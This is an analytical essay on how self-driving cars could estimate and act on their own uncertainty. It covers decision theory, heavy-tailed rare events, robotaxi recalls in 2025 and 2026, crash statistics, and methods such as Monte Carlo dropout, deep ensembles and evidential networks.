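The planner used only the average of the five models' estimates, so it would have done the same if all five had agreed on 1.08%. This example therefore doesn't yet show why the car should report its epistemic uncertainty separately.

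Decision theorists raised this objection long before anyone applied it to cars. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, argued that a decision made without further information must use the mean of the possible probabilities, not the median. The median of the five estimates here is 0.1%, and a car that used it would drive on. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* concludes that it is not worth describing uncertainty about such probabilities when people must take final action on the information they have now. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) also starts from the decision and focuses on choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under averaged beliefs. On this view, the four extra models were useful because they changed the average, and the planner had no further use for the models' disagreement.

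Manchingal and colleagues argue that one probability is not enough. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1 in 52. Someone holding an unknown deck, which might have duplicate or missing cards, could also answer "1 in 52" but would know much less. The researchers would represent this kind of ignorance with a second-order measure, such as an interval or set of probabilities.

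A planner that receives a set of estimates still needs a rule for acting on them. One option is minimax, which chooses the action with the least bad worst case. If four models give 0.05% and one gives 0.5%, the average is 0.14%, and a car that uses the average drives on, while one that guards against the worst estimate brakes. Minimax lets disagreement change the action immediately, but a single oversensitive model could make the car brake constantly for no reason. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who averages, but weaker against someone who rejects averaging and accepts the extra caution.

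### When the car can find out more

A better reply is that, even if we accept averaging, the objection works only if the car has to choose between driving on and braking straight away. A real car can often get more information first.

Pearl (1987), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, agrees that a single bet depends only on the average. He argues that being unsure about a probability means that further evidence could easily change it. In one of his examples, a patient arrives at a specialist clinic with a 10% chance of stomach cancer, and the doctor may want to ask many questions before deciding on an invasive examination. If the probability is still 10% afterwards, the doctor may reasonably go ahead, because further questions would no longer change it much.

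A car can face a similar choice. Suppose that for a cost of 0.1 it could slow slightly and find out which of its five models was right:

| Option | Expected cost if all models give 1.08% | Expected cost if four give 0.1% and one gives 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Brake now | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Find out which model is right, then decide | 1.1 | 0.7 |

When the models agree, the car gains no information about them, so it wastes the 0.1 and then brakes anyway. When they disagree, the true figure has a four-in-five chance of being 0.1%, in which case the car drives on at an expected loss of 0.5, and a one-in-five chance of being 5%, in which case it brakes at a loss of 1. The total expected loss is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.7. The average is the same in both columns, so the planner needs the spread to choose correctly.

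This example makes the reply look stronger than it is, because a second look at a road seldom reveals which model is right. It may instead reveal whether a person is there. If it revealed that with certainty, the loss from looking first would be only about 0.11 in either column, and disagreement between the models would no longer matter. Howard proved that, in general, knowing the outcome is worth at least as much as knowing the right probability.

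So the best source of information doesn't always depend on whether the uncertainty is epistemic. Rain on a lens causes aleatoric uncertainty, yet the car may resolve it by wiping the lens or moving closer. McAllister and colleagues include such actions in their proposal, for example moving to get a better view. But when the car meets an unfamiliar motorised tricycle, a second sharp image may not reduce the network's uncertainty. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) recommends that analysts sometimes consider only epistemic uncertainty, because decision-makers can't reduce the aleatoric kind. That makes sense for random variation in flood levels, but less for a car that can change what its sensors record.

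Deciding when to ask for help is a better use for a separate estimate of what the car doesn't know. If the networks disagree about a sharp image, the car probably lacks knowledge that a remote worker has. If they all give a blurred shape about a 50% chance of being a person, the remote worker would see the same blur, and slowing down is likely to be more useful. The car would have to ask early, because a worker who takes several seconds to respond can't help with a decision it must make within one second.

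The separate estimate can also help engineers decide what data to collect. Bickford Smith and colleagues criticise the usual split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but say it has clear utility here. A fleet could save the scenes on which its models disagree most for people to label. However, they warn that mutual information, the standard measure of this disagreement, can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty further data would eventually remove. They think it is often better to treat it as a rough measure of how much new data would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters in the short run.

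More data may not help if it comes from the same setting as the existing data. Young (2026) proves this with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training examples come from one setting, where the answers are fair coin flips. The question is about a second setting, where the answer depends only on a hidden fact that had no effect on the training data. The uncertainty about that answer is exactly 1 bit, and the standard measure counts all of it as epistemic. A billion more examples from the first setting would not reduce it, but one observation from the second would remove it.

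Young's mathematics applies to idealised cases, but the practical advice seems sound. A company that is unsure how its cars behave in snow can't find out by driving more miles in a dry city. Young also shows that when only a small share of the data comes from the setting that matters, halving that share doubles the number of examples needed. Another of his results is that, under some training methods, networks can come to agree completely while the true epistemic uncertainty remains. In the braking example, all five models could then give 0.1% for a scene that none of them had learned to interpret.

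Disagreement between models also matters when many cars share the same software. Suppose a car drives on in the scene where the five models disagree, and hits someone. The model that gave 5% becomes much more credible, and the estimate for the next car in an identical scene rises from 1.1% to 4.6%. If all five models had given 1.08%, and the company had no other reason to doubt them, the estimate would stay the same. Howard found a similar effect with nuclear power stations, where one failure can significantly increase the probability of failure at another plant in the same group. A company deciding whether to take its fleet off the road after one crash therefore needs to know how much the models disagreed, as well as their average estimate.

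### Probabilities and judgment

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that "probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty". She thinks the models in these cars cannot cope with missing information or assess whether their own estimates are good enough for the situation.

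One of her examples is a Cruise robotaxi that turned left across traffic in June 2022. It had chosen a feasible path, but halfway through the turn it braked hard and stopped in the junction. Its software had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, which was impossible at that car's speed. The oncoming car went straight on and hit the robotaxi, injuring people in both vehicles.

This crash exposes a weakness in the braking example, which gives stopping a small penalty everywhere. Suppose stopping in the middle of a junction brings a 2% chance of a collision with a penalty of 500. The expected penalty for braking is then 1 + 0.02 × 500, or 11, and the threshold for braking rises from 0.2% to 2.2%. With the same estimate of 1.1%, the car should now keep going. A planner can include such penalties only if its developers thought of them or it can calculate them while driving.

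Cummings (2021) explains judgment more fully in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*. People interpret a scene partly from what they sense and partly from what they expect, so a driver can infer where a lane marking runs under snow. She ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Staying in a lane requires skill, stopping at a stop sign requires following a rule, recognising a sign half hidden by leaves requires knowledge, and dealing with several conflicting signs requires expertise. She argues that machine learning does well at the lower end of this scale but lacks the reasoning needed at the upper end.

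She illustrates this with a driverless shuttle that met a lorry reversing slowly towards it. The lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not drive in reverse, and the two collided. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of collision would not have enabled the shuttle to reverse.

In 2021, Cummings expected this kind of reasoning to remain beyond machine learning for the foreseeable future. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, or at least less certain, because Waymo has added a model of images and language to interpret rare scenes. But her point about the limits of probabilities doesn't depend on the forecast. A probability is useful only if the software has considered the right possibility and has a suitable action available. Uber's software at Tempe had not considered the right possibility.

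Another of Cummings's examples supports passing on uncertainty. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, a model had estimated where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed its true position. This conflict was good evidence that something was wrong, and software that kept both estimates could have slowed the car. Cummings uses the crash to argue for keeping models up to date, which would also have helped, but only for types of bus that the developers knew about.

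Regulators could test how a car behaves without settling whether its software has judgment. A 2026 Streetsblog opinion piece calls on NHTSA to make manufacturers show that a robotaxi recognises situations outside its "normal playbook", takes a safe default action when its confidence drops, and gives authorised people a reliable way to intervene. The piece acknowledges that robotaxis can be safer than human drivers on average, citing an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, but notes that crash statistics miss other problems, such as cars obstructing emergency responders.

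A manufacturer could pass such a test with cautious fixed rules and no uncertainty estimate, and that might be acceptable. The harder problem is choosing the test scenes. If NHTSA announced them in advance, manufacturers could train their cars to handle them, and a pass would be little evidence that the cars could recognise other unfamiliar scenes.

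## How much of driving lies outside what was planned for?

A regulator could keep its test scenes secret, but it would still have to choose them from some list, and nobody can list everything a car might meet. How much this matters depends on how often the missing situations come up, which engineers can estimate from what a fleet has already met. Recall reports from 2025 and 2026 describe some situations that robotaxis handled badly.

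### Why the list stays incomplete

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that the industry's safety standards emphasise hazards already identified, although ISO 21448 does ask developers to consider unknown ones. This focus works well for a machine in a closed factory, where the designers control what comes near it, but nobody controls what people bring onto a public road.

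New combinations of ordinary things may be a bigger difficulty than strange objects. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is probably a pedestrian, so the car should stop, let them cross and drive on. If the pole is loose, the person is probably a construction worker, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of these two scenes for the software to learn the difference.

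Driving conditions combine in too many ways for anyone to test them all. If engineers described each scene with just 20 yes-or-no factors, such as rain, darkness or a cyclist, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, possible scenes. Testing every pair of factors is far less work, since there are 190 pairs with four combinations each, or 760 combinations. This would catch a failure that occurs whenever it is both dark and raining, but it could miss one that also requires a cyclist.

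Roads also change after engineers have collected their data. Koopman mentions construction detours, closures for foot races, and Halloween. Even common situations can be missing from the data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or in construction zones.

Closed courses and simulators can't fill these gaps by themselves. Koopman (2018) points out in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that they test only what somebody has thought of. Driving on public roads can reveal other situations, but this may take a very long time.

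### The heavy tail

Koopman illustrates the problem with two imaginary cases. In both, cars meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and the developer drives a billion test miles. The cases differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are:

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
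| Surprises in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the test cars meet each one about ten times, so engineers have a good chance of finding and fixing them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, nearly every surprise is different, so a billion miles of driving and about a thousand fixes still leave about 99,000 kinds and make the cars only 1% better.

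More generally, suppose there are K equally common kinds, each occurring r times per mile, and engineers fix each kind as soon as they see it. After m miles, the expected rate of surprises is

K × r × e^(−rm)

With 100,000 kinds, this rate takes about 69 billion miles to fall by half. Waymo had driven just over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very rare events together make up a substantial share of the total. Real roads probably have some common surprises and a great many rare ones. A developer would then progress rapidly at first and much more slowly later. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, warns that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never achieve acceptable safety. He concludes that cars will also need a way to detect when they encounter a surprise.

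The argument describes a possibility, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. His arithmetic also assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. Some fixes will do more, because training on flooded streets might also help with a burst water main. Others may do less, or may introduce a new fault, as a Waymo software release did in 2025. The size of the tail therefore needs to be measured.

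### Counting miles and counting kinds

The usual way to judge a fleet is to count miles and crashes. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, we can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely:

e^(−λn) < 0.05, which means λ > 3.0/n

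By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the death rate after n miles without a death is about 3/n. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this rule to automated vehicles, using the rate for human drivers in the United States, which was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars were no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites the paper as an argument for measures other than side-by-side comparisons.

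The calculation also assumes that the cars and roads stay the same. A company that updates its software every few weeks and expands to new cities is adding up miles from somewhat different systems. The formula doesn't include a way to decide how much the older miles should still count, so regulators have to judge that themselves.

The rule of three also can't show whether the next failure will be of a familiar kind. For this, statisticians can use the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to an idea of Alan Turing's. If a log contains N events, and N₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

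P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose a fleet logs 100 situations that its software handled badly. Engineers sort them into 40 construction zones, 28 emergency scenes, 15 flooded roads, 9 school buses and 8 others, each of a different kind. Eight kinds appear only once, so the chance that the next such situation will be of a new kind is about 8/100, or 8%.

This works because we can treat any event in the log as if it had come last. That event would have been a new kind only if no other event matched it, which is true of exactly 8 of the 100 events. The number of kinds seen only once therefore indicates how much engineers have not yet seen.

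This estimate could distinguish Koopman's two cases long before a billion miles. After 100 million miles, each would have produced about 100 surprises. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, about 37 kinds would have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is a new kind would be about 37%. If there were 100,000 kinds, nearly all the surprises would be of kinds seen only once, and the estimated chance would be close to 100%.

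The estimate depends on how engineers sort the log. If they count a flooded road at night separately from a flooded road by day, the share of one-offs goes up. Like the rule of three, the estimate assumes that the next event comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones. It also treats harmless and deadly surprises the same. Even so, a developer could track it over time with a fixed set of categories, and it would be useful for regulators to ask for it.

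### What robotaxis met in 2025 and 2026

When a US company recalls automated driving software, it writes a report to NHTSA describing the fault, and usually fixes the software remotely. These reports don't include full logs, so researchers can't use them to calculate a Good-Turing estimate. But they show whether the trouble came from situations nobody foresaw or from familiar ones that the cars handled badly.

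**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

Floods are a familiar hazard, and the software had recognised this one as possibly dangerous, but its response was inadequate, much as Uber's was at Tempe. If the software judged that the water was probably shallow, a better estimate of the danger might have helped, but the report doesn't show what probability, if any, the software calculated. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrows the operational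 design domain without requiring the car to detect anything.

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars were designed to follow this rule, and also to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software determined that they were in its way. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and knew of 12 related traffic citations but no collisions.

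Engineers had planned for school buses and priority vehicles, but they had missed how the features for handling them would interact after a change to a third part of the software. A list of road scenes would not have contained this problem, because it arose inside the car.

Waymo installed a fix in November. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* reports that the Austin school district had counted at least 19 violations by December, including five after Waymo said it had updated its software. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March 2026. Koopman cites the district's failed attempt to help train the cars as a sign that retraining may not fix a known problem. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct.

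In one of the Austin cases, a Waymo car responded sensibly to uncertainty by requesting help, but the remote worker who replied made a mistake. On 12 January 2026, the car stopped for a school bus and sent the worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, says that the worker answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

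**Freeway construction.** In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives two possible reasons for such behaviour: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

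Construction zones are about as foreseeable as floods, but an uncertainty estimate might reveal a failure to recognise one. One of Waymo's remedies is new software that slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, even if it has not confirmed this.

**Smoke and emergency scenes.** On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene. No cones blocked the way. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with a remote worker's guidance. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because its software might fail to detect heavy smoke. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes this as the only event of its kind in its experience, so it would count towards N₁ in a Good-Turing estimate.

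This is perhaps the closest of these cases to an unplanned scenario, though the report doesn't describe what Zoox had tested. Fires are common, but smoke rarely hides an emergency scene that has no cones around it. Emergency scenes in general are a recurring problem. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the top US car safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

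**Other road users.** Zoox also recalled 270 vehicles after a crash in Las Vegas in April 2025. If another car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, a Zoox car travelling above 40 mph could make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would keep going, and plan its path accordingly, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). Of these recalls, this one best fits the argument for measuring uncertainty at runtime. Drivers often edge out of driveways, and a car that allowed for the other driver either stopping or continuing could have slowed down.

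A month later, Zoox filed another recall for a fault that resembled part of the Cruise crash. A stopped car might start moving again after losing track of a person lying beside it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). Zoox said it had a separate system to detect impacts and alert remote staff.

So most of these failures involved known situations, which weakens the claim that cars mainly need protection from things nobody could have imagined. Koopman would still call them edge cases, because he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data. He also says that any mistake without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. This seems too broad. More examples of floods might have taught the car to stop, but a simple rule might have worked too. And a definition that covers every such mistake doesn't help measure how many are due to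 novelty.

Recalls are also a biased sample. A company has reason to recall its software when a fault is likely to recur, but after a strange one-off event it may fix the software quietly or not at all. The tail of rare events could therefore be heavy without producing many recalls.

The recalls suggest that failures in a fleet are not independent. The seven cars in the Bay Area ran similar software and met similar conditions on the same day. Counting them as seven independent events would overstate how much information the log contains. It would also make new kinds of failure look rarer in a Good-Turing estimate, because all seven were of the same kind.

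### Does a good average settle the matter?

The strongest evidence against worrying about rare situations is that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. They excluded freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate.

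Companies report very minor bumps to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report them at all. The researchers therefore read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is the 68% reduction Streetsblog cited (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

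Waymo publishes more recent figures, which cover five metropolitan areas to June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with airbag deployments than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

There are several reasons to be cautious about comparing Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. Judging whether someone would call the police is subjective, although Teoh and colleagues included doubtful cases to be conservative. Their human figures for San Francisco cover Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Only about half of the Waymo cars that crashed had anyone inside, which reduces injuries without making the driving better. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without matching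 a careful driver.

The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. They had none in those 50 million miles, but at the human rate the expected number was only about 1.1. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain a two-thirds reduction in all crashes, and earlier studies with other methods found similar results. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Zipper argued in January, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), that the question was still open. The newer evidence weakens that argument for Waymo's crashes overall, but not for deaths.

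Waymo's record also limits how much harm rare situations can have caused so far. The company's own figures imply that its cars avoided about 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles. Rare situations would have to cause about 20 more to cancel that benefit, but the cars had only about one serious crash of any kind over that distance. Someone who cares only about total harm can reasonably accept a car that sometimes fails in strange ways.

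But Waymo's cars already recognise their limits to some extent, as the car in Austin did when it requested help, so this doesn't show that a car can do without that ability. Koopman describes today's robotaxi services as a hybrid of computer and human drivers, and the crash figures measure the two together. We would need to know how the cars perform without remote help to work out how much recognising their limits contributes. Koopman also thinks that getting cars to recognise when they need help is far from solved.

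An average also covers only the conditions in which its data were collected. The study by Teoh and colleagues ends in December 2024, before any of the events that led to these recalls, and it excludes the freeways on which Waymo later had trouble with construction zones. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not change the average, though the same decision could be fatal if a child were crossing.

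A rare event can also affect many cars at once. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman considers a power cut that puts all the traffic lights out. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars handled it correctly, 20 would still be in trouble at the same time. Human drivers also make mistakes, but cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at once. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a malfunction in Wuhan, China, left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the road. A fleet could perform well on average for years before an earthquake revealed such a weakness.

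The objection also works only for Waymo. Understanding Robots estimates that Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles and Zoox about 100, while Tesla has registered at least 158 cars without steering wheels or pedals in Texas. There is not yet good data on the safety of Tesla's driverless cars. A company with a short record can't point to a reassuring average and has probably encountered fewer rare situations, so it has more need for cars that can detect when a situation is beyond their abilities.

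### Models that reason about new scenes

Some developers hope cars will cope better with rare situations if their software can work out what to do in unfamiliar scenes. In January 2026 the chip company Nvidia announced Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models designed for this purpose. Such models take in camera images, reason about the scene in words and produce a path for the car. They build on training with a wide range of images and text, so they can use knowledge that is missing from driving data.

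This is a good reply to the heavy-tail argument because it challenges the assumption that each kind of surprise needs its own fix. A model that understands what construction workers do might handle both of Koopman's stop-sign scenes without training on either. It could also suggest an action, which an uncertainty estimate can't do. A car that is merely unsure about a hand-held sign may stop and wait for help, while one that understands the sign can carry on safely.

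It is less clear how much such a model would have helped with the recalls. It might have recognised the ramp closure signs in Phoenix or the smoke at the fire, but in San Antonio the car had already detected the water. At the school buses, according to Waymo's report, the software "reasoned that it should proceed" because it had concluded that the car was in the way. The software probably did not reason in words, as Alpamayo does, but a model that does can also start from a false premise.

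In 2025, before the flood and construction failures, Waymo described its own model of images and language for rare scenes. The company still had to recall its cars for driving into a flood. The recall reports don't reveal whether the model was active or what it output, so these events don't show that the approach fails.

A model's written explanation may also sound sensible when the model has misread the scene, and the path it chooses may not follow from the explanation. Koopman thinks that machine learning is "uneven at best at faking common sense". Models have improved quickly, so this may become less true, but uneven ability is a particular problem for a car because engineers and remote staff have fewer chances to learn which strange scenes a model gets wrong if it interprets most of them correctly.

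To measure whether reasoning shrinks the tail of rare situations, a company could run the old and new software on the same roads, log the situations that each handles badly, and compare how often new kinds appear. If the new model generalises, it should handle fewer new kinds of situation badly from the first day, before engineers have fixed any individually. Any that remain would include scenes in which the model's reasoning was wrong. To catch those while driving, the car would need a warning that doesn't depend on the same reasoning.

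## How can a driving system estimate its own ignorance?

Disagreement between networks could give such a warning, and so could a check on how closely a scene resembles the training data. Researchers have built several families of methods on these two ideas. Most began as ways to classify images, but many also work on lidar data or planned paths.

### Bayesian networks and dropout

A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and ordinary training settles on a single value for each. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights. Engineers start with a prior, which describes the weights that seem plausible before any training, and the data turn it into a posterior, which favours weights that fit the training examples. To classify an image x, the software should average the answers of every possible network, weighted by the posterior:

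p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here y is the answer, w the weights and D the training data. The spread of the networks' answers represents epistemic uncertainty, and it should be wide when few training images resemble x.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network. One approximation, variational inference, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically a separate bell curve for each weight. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that this doubles the number of values to learn, because each curve needs a mean and a width. Another approach draws samples that follow the true posterior more faithfully but takes much more computing.

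Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, described an approximation that takes less computation and uses dropout, a technique many engineers already used. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which helps prevent the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, and the software runs the same image through the network many times with different units missing. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance measures its uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani showed mathematically that this approximates a Bayesian model. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining.

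In one experiment, researchers trained networks on measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii, then asked for values far outside the training period. With dropout off, a network confidently predicted an absurd value. With dropout on, the predictions were still absurd, but they varied widely between runs, which gave a reason to distrust them.

### Kendall and Gal's two uncertainties

Earlier vision models of this kind estimated either noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) or the model's own ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, estimated both in one model, and their paper established the distinction in computer vision. They tested the model on estimating the distance to every pixel in an image and on labelling every pixel with a class.

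For distance, the network has two outputs per pixel: an estimate ŷ and a variance σ², which represents the noise. If the true distance is y, training minimises

L = (y − ŷ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

Suppose the estimate is wrong by 4 metres. If the network outputs a σ of 1 metre, the loss is 8.0. A σ of 4 metres reduces it to 1.9, but a σ of 20 metres raises it again to 3.0, because the second term penalises large values of σ. The loss is therefore lowest when σ matches the typical size of the network's errors on similar pixels, so nobody has to label the images with the correct uncertainty. Kendall and Gal used a version of this loss based on absolute errors, which worked better in practice.

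They took the variance of ŷ across 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout as the epistemic part and the average of σ² as the aleatoric part. To check that the two behaved differently, they trained the distance network on a quarter, a half and all of a set of outdoor photographs, then tested it on other outdoor photographs and on pictures of rooms:

| Training data | Test images | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
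|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the outdoor set | Outdoor | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half | Outdoor | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All | Outdoor | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter | Indoor | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All | Indoor | 0.461 | 4.87 |

More training data reduced the epistemic variance and left the aleatoric variance almost unchanged. Unfamiliar images raised only the epistemic variance. Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty matters most when data are plentiful, because the data remove most of the epistemic uncertainty. It also matters most when a system must respond in real time, because σ takes almost no computation. Epistemic uncertainty matters when data are scarce and when safety is at stake, because a system needs it to recognise situations unlike its training data.

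Modelling epistemic uncertainty is valuable in a self-driving car because the car is safety-critical. But developers' huge datasets reduce the need for it, and the car's need to respond in real time makes it harder to do. On a standard set of road scenes, modelling epistemic uncertainty raised the network's score for labelling pixels only from 67.1 to 67.2, so the main reason to model it has to be detecting unfamiliar scenes.

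The results support that case with two qualifications. First, epistemic variances are not directly comparable between networks, so engineers would need to choose a new alarm threshold each time they retrained. The network trained on all the data had a lower variance on unfamiliar rooms (4.87) than the network trained on a quarter of the data had on familiar outdoor scenes (7.73). Second, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were less cleanly separated when the networks labelled pixels. When the network trained on road scenes processed indoor images, its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric measure also more than doubled.

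### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually about five. Engineers train each one for the same task, but with different random starting weights and a different ordering of the training data. In the car, every network processes the same frame. The software averages their predictions and measures how much they differ, for example with the entropy calculation in the first section.

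Training an ensemble of separate networks is simpler than Bayesian inference and has generally worked better. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, it works better because networks with different starting points tend to settle on quite different solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Dropout produces variations on one solution, so its runs may agree about an unfamiliar object when separately trained networks would disagree. Researchers now judge other methods against ensembles, although some of the ensembles' advantage disappears once engineers calibrate the individual networks.

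An ensemble costs less if its networks share most of their weights. In BatchEnsemble, each member has only a small set of multipliers that adjust the shared weights. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Zamyatin and colleagues found in 2026 that the members of such an ensemble behaved almost identically. Members this similar would rarely disagree, even about something unusual like a horse in the road. Sharing fewer layers allows more disagreement but saves less money.

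### Evidential networks

An evidential network needs only one run per frame. Instead of a probability for each class, it outputs an amount of evidence, eₖ. With K classes, the usual formulas are

S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1), pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S, u = K / S

where pₖ is the probability of class k and u is the uncertainty due to lack of evidence. Together, the values eₖ + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities.

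Suppose the only classes are "cyclist" and "pedestrian". If the network outputs 49 units of evidence for each, S is 100, both probabilities are 0.5 and u is 0.02. If it outputs no evidence for either, both probabilities are still 0.5, but u is 1. A single run of the network can therefore distinguish strong but conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

It is hard to train a network to output little evidence for things it has never seen, because nobody can label training images with the right amount of evidence as they can with classes. Gillis and Trappenberg note that basic evidential networks tend to be overconfident about input very unlike their training data. Developers can add unfamiliar images to the training set and teach the network to output low evidence for them. This works only to the extent that those images resemble what the car later meets, and a developer who includes horses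 may not think to include sofas. In their 2025 paper, Manchingal and colleagues add that with many evidential training objectives, epistemic uncertainty doesn't fall as the data grow. This is a serious fault, because more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty.

### Distance from the training data

Another family measures familiarity directly. Before a classifier chooses a class, its inner layers turn the image into a list of numbers called features, and images that look alike to the network have similar features. After training, engineers can calculate the centre of each class in this space. While driving, the software measures the distance d from a new object's features to each centre. One method converts this distance into a score:

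exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here σ is a length scale that the engineers choose. An object one σ from the centre of "cyclist" scores 0.61 for that class, while an object four σ away scores 0.0003. Unlike softmax outputs, these scores need not sum to 1. A horse can score close to zero for "person", "cyclist" and "post", so the software can represent "none of the above".

This works only if the horse's features are far from every centre. A classifier needs only the features that separate its own classes. If it distinguishes cyclists from people and posts mainly by their width, it may give a horse features close to those of cyclists. Developers therefore constrain training so that very different images have different features. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, one method of this type can match a deep ensemble at recognising unfamiliar images while using little more computation than a single network. But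 they warn that the results are sensitive to architecture and training, and Manchingal and colleagues argue that the commonly used constraints do not effectively improve detection.

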